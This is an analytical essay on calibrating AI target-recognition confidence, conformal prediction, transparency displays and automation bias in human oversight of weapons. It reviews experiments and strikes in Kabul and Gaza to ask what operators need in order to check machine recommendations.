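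Calibration figures for military targets are harder to find. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, note that an existing set of military drone images lacks the variety of real conditions, and they turn to thermal and night imagery. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, but it reports detector performance without calibration figures. According to *COD10K-C* (2026), researchers have usually tested software that finds camouflaged objects, such as soldiers in ghillie suits, on clean images.

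Lehmann and colleagues also checked 152 papers on models for satellite and aerial imagery and found none that reported calibration. A lawyer who asks a supplier how well calibrated a detector is in haze may find that nobody has measured it.

### Sets of labels and abstention

Software can also give a set of labels that is likely to contain the right one. The usual method is *conformal prediction*. Engineers take, say, 99 labelled pictures that the network did not train on. For each, they subtract the score of the correct label from one, so a higher number means a worse prediction. To include the right label 90 per cent of the time, they take the 90th smallest of the 99 numbers. If it is 0.85, the software lists every label that scores at least 0.15. If a new picture scores 0.60 for military truck, 0.30 for civilian lorry and 0.10 for bus, the software lists the first two, and the operator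 can see that the vehicle may be a civilian lorry.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right label at least 90 per cent of the time on average. This holds even if the network is poor, though a poor network produces large sets. The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means roughly that the new pictures and the 99 come from the same source and could be swapped without anyone noticing. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of this assumption "all too common".

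*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held for medical images like those used for calibration, but failed when the kind of image changed or when only the mix of labels changed. The mix would change in the same way if a detector were moved from the road where 30 per cent of trucks are military to the one where 2 per cent are.

An average can also hide a complete failure on a rare class. If ambulances make up 1 per cent of vehicles, the software could leave "ambulance" out of the set for every ambulance and still be right 90 per cent of the time overall. Engineers can calibrate each class separately, but they need enough pictures of ambulances to do it.

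*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes adapting to new conditions by giving more weight to calibration pictures that resemble the new pictures. This works if the weights are correct and the relation between pictures and labels has not changed. When conditions drift gradually, engineers can favour recent pictures, but the guarantee weakens as the drift grows.

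Preparing for the worst case is safer but less informative. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested methods on varying mixtures of 26 kinds of data. The standard method included the right label less often than required in some mixtures. A worst-case version met the requirement in all of them, but it included the right label far more often than it needed to. That usually means listing more labels, and an operator can do little with a list that contains almost every label.

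Aviation researchers are adapting the method too. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) discusses using it to find runways from the air, where the output is a box around the runway. Unlike runway detectors, weapons have to work against people who change their appearance because they know what the software looks for.

No set can include a label that the engineers left out. For an object outside the list, the software needs to be able to abstain, giving no label and passing the case to a person. The simplest approach is to abstain whenever confidence is low, but this fails when the software gives wrong labels high confidence. Discarding the least confident tenth of the labels normally makes the rest more accurate, but in the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, this gain gradually disappeared as the corruption got worse. *Evidence-Guided Unknown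 Rejection* instead adds a separate check that an object has enough in common with its best label, even if that label beats all the others.

For a supervised weapon, engineers also have to decide what happens after the software abstains, because abstaining protects nobody if the weapon attacks anyway when the operator is busy.

### Confidence that language models state

Language models can state how likely their own answers are to be correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each and had them give a probability with every answer. A model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25 per cent would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103. Five did worse than guessing, and the worst of them scored 0.367.

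One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. A single volunteer is weak evidence, but the result counts against a general rule that people handle uncertainty better than models do. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models tended to state 25 per cent confidence on these and were right more often than that, so if anything they were too cautious.

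The mathematics experiment went much worse. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model chose conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling, and stated its estimated probability for each.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The stated chances of settling a conjecture averaged 62 per cent, but the model settled only 10 per cent of the conjectures. The ranking was still useful: in about 71 per cent of comparisons between a conjecture the model settled and one it did not, the settled one had the higher stated chance. If a language model that summarises intelligence behaved like this, an operator could use its figures to decide what to look at first, but it would be a mistake to read "80 per cent" as four chances in five. The study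 covers one model on one kind of task, and few conjectures fell in the upper bands.

Some of the overconfidence probably comes from how the model chose the conjectures. Anyone who keeps only the cases with high estimates will keep many that are high by mistake. The same thing happens when software scores thousands of people or vehicles and passes the top fifty to an operator. Even if the scores are well calibrated over everything the software examines, the top fifty will tend to be too high. Engineers should therefore measure calibration on the cases that operators receive.

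### Knowledge that is more than luck

An operator can reach the right conclusion from information that gives no good reason to believe it. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) examines such cases using the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one, a soldier in a tank is aiming at a building that is a lawful target. A normally reliable data feed shows civilians walking past, but the enemy has secretly replaced the feed to stop the attack. Civilians really are walking past, and the feed's past reliability seems to justify the soldier's belief, but the belief is true only by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who described the problem in 1963.

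Using a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, Devitt considers whether the soldier would still believe civilians were there if there were none. The false feed would show them anyway, so the soldier does not know that they are there. An armed force that only compared the soldier's report with the facts would count the identification as a success and keep using the compromised feed.

Devitt then considers what could justify a belief. *Reliabilism* requires that a reliable process produced the belief, but not that anyone can explain the process. This suits neural networks, which engineers can test without being able to explain each output. *Virtue epistemology* adds that the success must come from competence, so an archer gets no credit when a gust of wind carries a bad shot to the bullseye. *Bayesian epistemology* treats belief as a matter of degree, to be revised as evidence arrives.

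Devitt combines the last two approaches. A drone could navigate using probabilities, but before using lethal force it would need appropriate human input and reflective knowledge, which includes an understanding of where its beliefs came from. For example, a drone might normally confirm a target with its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it lost communications and had only the camera, it might have to withdraw. Devitt also expects people to demand far more competence from such a weapon than from a soldier, because one fault could recur in hundreds of copies.

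The rule "act only on knowledge" is hard for operators to follow because knowledge has to be true, and nobody can check that separately when deciding. An operator can instead check whether the information came from a process that works and is still working. Even then, reliability depends on how someone describes the situation. A detector may be reliable for trucks in daylight and unreliable for trucks in haze, and the truck on the screen may be in both daylight and haze, so someone has to decide which test results apply.

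Devitt concludes that people controlling these weapons need knowledge that is "safe, not lucky." This is a stricter standard than the reasonable certainty the law requires, but it is still a good aim for designers because it gives them a reason to show the operator where information came from and whether anything has happened to the source.

### What a machine's report has to carry

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that an autonomous platform's log condense uneventful periods and draw attention to change or ambiguity. The log would include surprising surroundings and any loss of sensors or communications that makes decisions worse. For a report about a single object to be usable as evidence, it also needs to carry the following, although whether operators use such details well is a separate question:

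- **The observation and the conclusion, separately.** The operator should be able to open the picture or recording behind the label.
- **The time of the observation.** This lets the operator judge how far the object may have moved, or how much it may have changed.
- **Provenance.** The report should name the sensor and the processing steps, and identify any other report that draws on the same source.
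- **The other possibilities.** These include the next most likely labels and the possibility that the object is of no known type.
- **A probability and its base rate.** If the software assumes that half of all trucks are military, the operator has to be able to see that.
- **The record behind the probability.** Operators need to know how many similar labels engineers have checked, how many were right and what counted as right.
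- **The tested conditions.** The report should warn the operator when the present weather, terrain or type of object falls outside them.
- **What is missing.** This covers failed sensors, lost links, checks that nobody has made and anything the system cannot detect, such as a white flag.

For the flagged truck, such a report might read: "One thermal camera detected this vehicle 11 minutes ago. It could be a military truck or a civilian lorry. It is about 28 per cent likely to be military, if 2 per cent of trucks here are. The system was tested on 1,200 trucks in clear weather but has not been tested in haze, and there is haze now. The radio receiver is offline. The entry in this morning's intelligence summary comes from the same camera."

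## Experiments on what operators are shown, 2014 to 2026

An operator would need time to read all the details in the sample report on the flagged truck, and might still approve the wrong vehicle. Since 2014, psychologists, many working with the American and Australian armed forces, have tested whether details like these help people tell a machine's good advice from its bad advice.

Many of the experiments draw on a theory of situation awareness, published in 1995 by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, that distinguishes three levels. At level 1, a person perceives what is present, such as a stopped truck and a running driver. At level 2, they understand what these things mean together, perhaps that the truck holds a bomb. At level 3, they anticipate what will happen next and how long they have. Each level depends on the one below it. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado saw the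 symbol on their screen correctly but misunderstood what had produced it, so they expected an attack that was not coming.

### A model of what the machine should show

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, applied Endsley's levels to the machine itself. Working for the US Army Research Laboratory, they proposed that a robot or planning program should show its operator three kinds of information:

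- Level 1: its current state, its goal and what it proposes to do.
- Level 2: its reasons, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3: what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are.

A drone might report that it is about to search the northern road because it does not have enough fuel for the longer one. It might also report that it should arrive in ten minutes, but that the effect of fog on its speed is uncertain.

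Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues thought an operator could sometimes do without the system's reasons. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome might be enough. This is plausible for a drone changing its route but harder to accept for a proposed target, because "fire at vehicle 12, 90 per cent chance of a hit" leaves out why the software considers vehicle 12 a target. Three years later, Bhaskara reviewed the research in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (2017) and noted that nobody had tested whether operators could do without the reasons.

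A good display should lower people's trust in a machine that is unreliable, so Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to make people trust machines more. The important question is whether people use a machine's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. They listed five possible outcomes: accepting right advice, overriding right advice, accepting wrong advice, overriding wrong advice and choosing correctly, and overriding wrong advice but making a different mistake.

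The gunship crew at Kunduz correctly rejected the open field that their fire control system had indicated, but then chose the hospital, which was also the wrong target. Most of the experiments offer people only two options, one of them right, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer. The experiments therefore make rejecting wrong advice look more useful than it would be to a crew searching a city for a building.

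### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of the model. College students defended a base using unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. For each mission, a program proposed two plans and recommended one, and the students chose between them.

Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. The second added the factors behind the program's recommendations, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in a text box and a chart. The chart's wedges showed how much each factor counted. The fullest display also marked which information was uncertain, using faded symbols and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

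The program recommended the wrong plan in three of every eight missions. Bhaskara's review gives the results with the two fuller displays and the gain at each step, from which the figures for the simplest display follow:

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

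At these rates, students would choose correctly in about 68 per cent of missions with the simplest display, 80 per cent when reasons were added, and 86 per cent when notes about uncertainty were added too. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct in 63 per cent. Reasons helped whether the recommendation was right or wrong, while the notes about uncertainty helped mainly when it was wrong. Mercado and colleagues found that the fuller displays did not increase response time or workload.

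The kind of mistake the program made probably explains much of this success. It went wrong because its calculations left out things such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, which the students had received messages about. When the students saw what the program had considered, they could notice what was missing. An operator looking at a flagged truck may know nothing that the software doesn't, and would then have little to check the software's list of reasons against.

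The explanations were also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so the experiment is good evidence that accurate reasons can help people combine their own information with a program's. It doesn't show what happens when the explanation is wrong too, or when the person choosing is tired, under fire or about to kill someone.

The fullest display combined predictions with uncertainty, so the experiment could not show which had helped. A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), added them one at a time. One display gave reasons, another added predictions, and the fullest also included uncertainty. Students again performed best with the fullest display and did not report more workload, but this time they took longer to respond when the display gave more information.

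The follow-up had moved the explanations to a separate area below the map and showed them mostly as text and sliding scales. That may be why people needed longer, though the experiment did not test the layout separately. People may also dislike a display that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface built on the same model and found that performance rose when the display showed uncertainty, while usability appeared to fall. An armed force that chose its displays by asking operators which they preferred might remove the most useful part.

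Bhaskara was more cautious about the follow-up because an early account of it gave too few statistics to show whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. The evidence that showing uncertainty helps therefore comes mainly from the 14-point rise in rejected recommendations that Mercado and colleagues measured.

### Adding the age of a report

In another series of experiments, Wright and colleagues varied the messages that a program called RoboLeader gave people guiding a convoy through a simulated city. The shortest message only recommended a change of route. A longer one added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the longest also included the age of the information, such as one hour.

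When people knew little about the alternative route, giving the reason made them less likely to accept bad advice. Adding the age of the information cancelled this benefit. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that the age was ambiguous. Fog reported an hour ago, for example, may have cleared or thickened, and people had to guess which.

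This complicates the case for giving the time of every observation. An operator still needs to know that a picture is old, but "11 minutes ago" leaves them to work out what may have changed. For a truck that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour, the display could draw a circle with a radius of 11 kilometres around its last observed position. The operator would see at once that the truck on the live video might be a different one. Researchers would still have to test whether the circle works better than the time alone.

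In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Here the program's reasons helped little, and they seemed to worsen the performance of people who had said they tended to rely on automation. Those people may have treated the explanation as a reason to stop checking.

### Explanations that increase agreement

An explanation can make right and wrong advice equally convincing. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* with 131 Australian undergraduates, who each completed 200 missions. In each mission they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

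The simpler display showed students how much weight the program gave each factor. The fuller display also showed how the program had calculated each vehicle's scores. When the program failed to account for rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the program's chart, so a careful student could find the mistake by comparing them.

About half the students also saw the program labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They learned beforehand that these labels meant 60 and 90 per cent. The labels were accurate, since the program was right in 30 of every 50 missions with the lower label and 45 of every 50 with the higher one.

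| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Seconds per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler, no confidence label | 85% | 72% | 11.9 |
| Fuller, no confidence label | 91% | 73% | 10.7 |
| Simpler, with confidence label | 87% | 72% | 11.4 |
| Fuller, with confidence label | 91% | 73% | 10.7 |

The fuller display helped students accept good advice and decide faster, but it barely changed how often they caught bad advice. They accepted more than a quarter of the program's wrong recommendations even with its error visible on the screen.

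Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two possible causes of a result like this. One is how well people can tell right advice from wrong, and the other is how willing they are to agree in general. If H is the share of right advice a person accepts and F is the share of wrong advice they accept, the two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means a person can't tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means they lean towards agreeing. Among students who saw no confidence label, the fuller display raised the average d′ from 1.79 to 2.18, but c also fell from −0.23 to −0.40.

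The students had become better at judging the advice but also more inclined to accept it, and the two changes cancelled out when the advice was wrong. Based on the average rates in the table, they would have accepted about 89 per cent of right advice and rejected about 77 per cent of wrong advice if their willingness to agree had stayed the same. For a system that recommends targets, that would usually be better than the actual rates of 91 and 73 per cent.

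Confidence labels had no overall effect. Students rejected 74 per cent of wrong advice labelled "somewhat" confident, but only 64 per cent of wrong advice labelled "highly" confident. The labels changed how willing students were to agree, but did not make them better at finding mistakes. Because the labels matched the program's accuracy exactly, this result suggests that good calibration may not be enough.

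Confidence scores may still be useful in other settings. The students had only 25 seconds and one task, and they had no way to get more information, which is often the best response to doubt. An operator who could send cases to a second analyst or wait for another picture could use low scores to decide when to do so.

Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier study, by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for handling in-flight icing. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence as it changed were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right, which is safe only if rejecting correct advice does no harm.

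Knowing that a system is usually right can also discourage people from checking it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tested 193 people on a similar vehicle task, who were told how reliable the program would be. Tatasciore and colleagues summarise that fuller explanations helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable program but not from the more reliable one. People may not have looked closely at the explanation when they expected the program to be right, and operators of a weapon that seldom makes mistakes may do the same.

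A later experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, found that more transparency made people less able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment with a simulated drone swarm in which transparency increased correct rejections, while reliability increased people's reliance on the swarm. The kind of mistake and people's ability and motivation to look for it seem to matter more than the amount of information on the screen.

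### Finding the hostile ship

In most of these experiments, participants judge which plan is better. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the problem of the truck driver, because its participants had to infer intent from movement. The 128 participants, recruited online, each steered a ship among six others on a screen resembling a radar display. One of the six was hostile, and it either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its course.

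About a quarter of the ships' movements were random, so a single move proved little. Participants could test a suspicion by changing course and watching which ship reacted, and could repeat this until they felt sure. In earlier experiments, people without help had identified the ship and its behaviour about half the time, compared with the one time in twelve expected from guessing.

After five moves, a program highlighted the ship it rated most likely to be hostile. This made people faster and more accurate, though still less accurate than they could have been. Giving half of them a sentence explaining why the program had chosen that ship made little difference. Patton and colleagues had warned that reading text can compete with watching the situation. A trail showing how the ship had responded to the last few turns might have conveyed the same reason without making people read.

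The task was easier than real identification in one important respect, because only the hostile ship reacted to the participant. At sea, a harmless captain may also change course to avoid a collision. Similarly, the airliner's silence was weak evidence for the crew of the Vincennes because an innocent flight could also have been silent. A machine that suggests a test to its operator should therefore also show how a harmless person would probably react.

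### Explaining the system before the task

Operators can use training, when they have more time, to learn how a system reasons. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) studied this with a program that advised people on how to steer a ship to avoid a collision. It gave its advice 16 seconds into each encounter, and people then had eight seconds to choose a turn.

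In an earlier study, people followed the program's advice 71 per cent of the time, although it was right 87 per cent of the time. When the program recommended a turn, they were much more willing to turn right, as the rules of navigation require, than left. Pharmer and colleagues changed the program to take the rules into account, and told 72 undergraduates so before they began. The students followed the advice more often than the people in the earlier study, and steered more safely as a result.

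The explanation can't be given all the credit, because the program had changed along with the instructions and the comparison was between separate studies. Still, the result suggests that teaching people the few rules a system follows before they use it is a sensible way to save time. In a second experiment, showing the program's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. People also followed its advice less on difficult problems, where it made more mistakes and they trusted it less.

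### What professionals have shown

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 suitable experiments on transparency, nine of them about military tasks. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task. Non-experts such as undergraduates can reveal how people read a screen, but they don't have an officer's training, habits or responsibilities.

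The most useful exception is a set of three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In two, displays showed the automatic equipment's activity next to the parts of the plant it controlled, and some operators also heard spoken messages. The operators found the work less complex and responded faster to faults. Their situation awareness improved when the messages included the cause of a failure as well as what had failed.

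In the third experiment, automation ran the whole plant, and two extra screens showed what it was doing. Operators with the screens understood the situation no better than those without them, noticed fewer abnormal readings, and checked the system's information less often. Perhaps they were watching the automation instead of the plant.

Both the place where the information appeared and how much the automation controlled had changed, so either could explain the poorer result. Still, the result is consistent with the Vincennes case, where altitude was missing from the large screens. A warning that a truck detector has not been tested in haze would be easier to use if it appeared on the truck's symbol rather than in a separate window.

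Nuclear plant operators provide better evidence than students about how trained people divide their attention. Experiments with them still can't show how a crew would behave when a missile appears to be approaching, because plant operators don't face an adversary who hides or tries to deceive them, and they don't have to decide whether to attack someone.

### Which information helped

| Information shown | Where it helped | Where it did little or did harm | Cost in time |
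|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a recommendation | Choosing vehicles and plans; changing a convoy's route | Identifying a hostile ship; rejecting miscalculated advice | Usually none, and sometimes a saving |
| Predicted results | Understanding what a squad's robot would do next | Saving fuel on a route | Usually none |
| Uncertainty about conditions | Rejecting wrong plans | Understanding a squad's robot | None in one experiment, longer decisions in its follow-up |
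| Confidence in the advice | Pilots dealing with ice | Choosing vehicles; avoiding ship collisions | No overall change when choosing vehicles |
| Age of the information | No benefit found | Changing a convoy's route | None found |
| The system's rules, taught beforehand | Avoiding ship collisions | Not compared | Training time only |

The squad's robot in the table was a simulated machine that carried soldiers' supplies. People understood its reasoning and predicted its behaviour better when it displayed the expected results, but displaying its uncertainty as well did not improve either further. In a route-planning experiment that Bhaskara reviewed, people who received predictions used more fuel than those who received only reasons.

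Transparency looks better across all the research than in these mixed examples. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* summarises Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of 89 experiments. On average, transparency reduced errors, increased speed and improved situation awareness, but it may also have led people to rely too much on a system that was wrong. For a weapon, this possible over-reliance matters more than the average gains, because most of an operator's value lies in the few cases where the machine has chosen the wrong target.

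*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people who saw the sensors' accuracy and the uncertainty of the results classified more targets correctly. They also took longer and had more work. The gain in accuracy is worth the added time and work when the target is a parked vehicle, but possibly not when it is an incoming missile.

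Designers can also avoid prompting people to agree with the system. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, separate information about a system's state from advice that influences a decision. Their example of advice includes telling the operator when the system has too little data to recommend anything. The operator then gets the picture and the warnings but no proposed target to accept.

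### Whether the person improves the result

All these experiments compare one display with another, and they don't usually show whether the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments to find out. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

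Combinations of people and AI tended to do badly at making decisions and better at creating things such as text. They did better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger one, but worse when the AI was stronger. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

The figures from Mercado and colleagues show how this can happen. An operator improves accuracy only if they correct more wrong recommendations than they spoil right ones. If r is the share of recommendations that are right, H the share of those that the operator accepts, and C the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects, the condition is:

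(1 − r) × C > r × (1 − H)

With the simplest display, where H was 0.76 and C was 0.55, the students would improve on the program only if it was right less than about 70 per cent of the time. Showing reasons raises this limit to 84 per cent, and showing uncertainty raises it to 88. If the program were right more often than the limit for a given display and the students behaved the same way, they would be less accurate than the program alone.

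In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students with the simpler display chose correctly in about 43 of 50 missions when the program's advice was labelled "highly" confident. They would have been right in 45 if they had always followed the advice.

A force may have good reason to keep the operator even when the system alone is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrongly. An operator who performed like the students with the fullest display would stop about 40 of the 50 wrong attacks but also reject about 105 lawful targets. Overall accuracy would fall from 95 to about 89 per cent. Most people would still prefer that result, because attacking civilians is much worse than letting a lawful target go. Vaccaro and colleagues measured performance by each task's own measure, and few tasks have one kind of mistake that is so much worse than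 the other.

The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that operators would still catch 81 per cent of mistakes when mistakes were rare. The students saw a wrong recommendation in three missions out of eight, so they had good reason to look for one. Someone who sees one in twenty missions, or one in a thousand, will probably check less carefully. A force can measure this by inserting known wrong targets into exercises at realistic rates and counting how many its operators approve.

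### Automation bias in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most likely to follow a machine's advice in a national-security task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave them advice from a human or an AI system, and recorded whether they changed their answers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People's answers also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in themselves, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

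The large sample makes this good evidence about the public in different countries. It is weaker evidence about soldiers, who must follow rules and can consult commanders and colleagues who may disagree with them. Horowitz and Kahn also could not randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, so other differences between people who know more and less about it may explain part of the pattern. Still, a short course that teaches officers what AI can do but not how it fails could plausibly make them follow it too readily. The Patriot crews' training had encouraged them to trust their system.

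The effect of describing an adviser as competent suggests that a display label such as "validated" or "high confidence" may persuade operators without helping them judge the case at hand. A record of how often the system was right in similar conditions is harder to reduce to a slogan, but the experiment does not show whether people would use it better than a label.

### How many vehicles one person can check

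Every detail an operator checks takes time away from something else. Robotics researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can handle with a formula called *fan-out*:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time it needs from the operator) + 1

Suppose each vehicle can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While the first vehicle works alone, the operator has time to attend to four others before returning to it, so one operator can handle five vehicles. The 1 added in the formula is the vehicle the operator is attending to.

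Now suppose the operator also has to verify each report, for example by opening the original picture and comparing it with a map. The time a vehicle can be left alone stays at 60 seconds, but each one needs more attention:

| Time to verify each report | Total attention per vehicle | Fan-out | Whole vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 seconds | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 4.0 | 4 |
| 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 3.0 | 3 |
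| 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 2.3 | 2 |
| 60 seconds | 75 seconds | 1.8 | 1 |

Fifteen seconds of checking reduces the number of vehicles an operator can handle from five to three. If a force assigns the operator five anyway, the operator must either leave some vehicles waiting or stop checking some reports.

A better display can recover a little of the loss. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students who saw no confidence labels took 11.9 seconds per correct decision with the simpler display and 10.7 with the fuller one. If an operator needed those times for each vehicle, the fuller display would raise the fan-out from 6.0 to 6.6, which is not enough for a seventh vehicle. With six vehicles, the operator would have about six seconds left in each round for more careful checking. The students were choosing vehicles rather than supervising them, so this only illustrates how large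 the effect could be.

Fan-out gives an upper limit on the number of vehicles one operator can control. An operator with five vehicles is busy for all 75 seconds of each round and has no time to answer a radio call. Workload can become excessive with fewer vehicles. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a simulated reconnaissance mission in which one operator controlled four vehicles in a benign setting. The operator's workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered whenever the operator had to communicate.

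The operator could save time by verifying only the reports that the system flags as doubtful. With three vehicles, routine attention takes 45 of every 75 seconds, which leaves 30 seconds for one careful check. This is enough if doubts arise one at a time, but haze may affect all three cameras at once, and three checks would need 90 seconds. Because the conditions that make a system unreliable often affect every vehicle in the same area, planners should base the number of vehicles on the worst minute they expect rather than on the average.

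If the operator is on the loop, a weapon can fire at a queued target before the operator has properly checked it. Suppose two weapons propose targets at the same moment, and each will fire after 30 seconds unless the operator vetoes the attack. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the operator can check the first target but will have only 10 seconds left for the second.

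## What decision-makers were told before strikes in Kabul, Gaza and Minab, 2021 to 2026

The Americans who launched a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had followed their target's car for about eight hours with continuous video from above. They had far more time than an operator with two weapons waiting to fire. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the other nine were his relatives.

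### Eight hours of video in Kabul

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, where the United States was evacuating people. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said in September 2021 that intelligence had pointed to another attack and included repeated references to a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews began following a white Corolla after it stopped at a compound that analysts linked to Islamic State. They watched the driver make several more stops and saw men load the car with containers that the team believed held explosives.

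New York Times reporters reconstructed the same day from security camera footage and interviews. Ahmadi had driven colleagues to and from work, collected a laptop, and filled containers with water at his office to take home.

The video was accurate, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it. White Corollas are common in Kabul, and an aid worker on an ordinary day also makes stops, carries a bag and loads heavy things into a car. An analyst who treats those three actions as independent signs, each twice as likely from a bomber as from anyone else, will multiply the odds that the driver is a bomber by eight. But if an innocent driver is just as likely to do all three, the odds should not change, however many hours of such behaviour the cameras record.

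Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his conclusions that November. He found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, together with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

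Said recommended placing someone with the strike team whose job is to question its conclusions. This seems right, because the team already had plenty of footage and needed another explanation to test against it. The team could have tested one by finding out who used the buildings where the car stopped. Knowing that an aid organisation occupied the office where Ahmadi filled the containers would have helped more than another hour of video.

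One piece of contrary information came too late. CNN reported that, seconds before the missile hit, the CIA warned that civilians were probably in the area. Even in this case, then, the late warning was a problem as well as the team's interpretation.

### Twenty seconds per person in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers were approving people as targets after about 20 seconds each. The names came from Lavender, a decision-support system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Six officers, speaking anonymously, described its use in the war that began in October 2023. They said that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

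According to the officers, staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent had been flagged correctly. The military then allowed units to rely on the list. This figure is the share of flags that were correct, so it already reflects the base rate. Among 37,000 people, it implies about 3,700 mistakes. If the sample contained 300 names, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000 because of sampling error alone.

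The figure also depends on the rating threshold for marking someone and on the definition of a militant, and a reviewer might not know either. The officers said that the number of people marked changed with the threshold, and a lower one would normally bring in more mistakes. One officer said that the training data had included civil defence workers, whom the law generally protects as civilians. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

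The officers said that in those 20 seconds they mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This could catch a mistake if a militant's phone had passed to a woman, but not to another man. It also could not distinguish a fighter from a policeman or rescue worker with similar communication patterns, which the officers described as a known kind of error. They did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen the person, and one of them said he had "zero added value as a human".

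The students tested by Mercado and colleagues had read messages that the program had not taken into account, but a reviewer who has only a name and a rating has no information to check the machine's conclusion against. Giving that reviewer five minutes would achieve little without access to the evidence.

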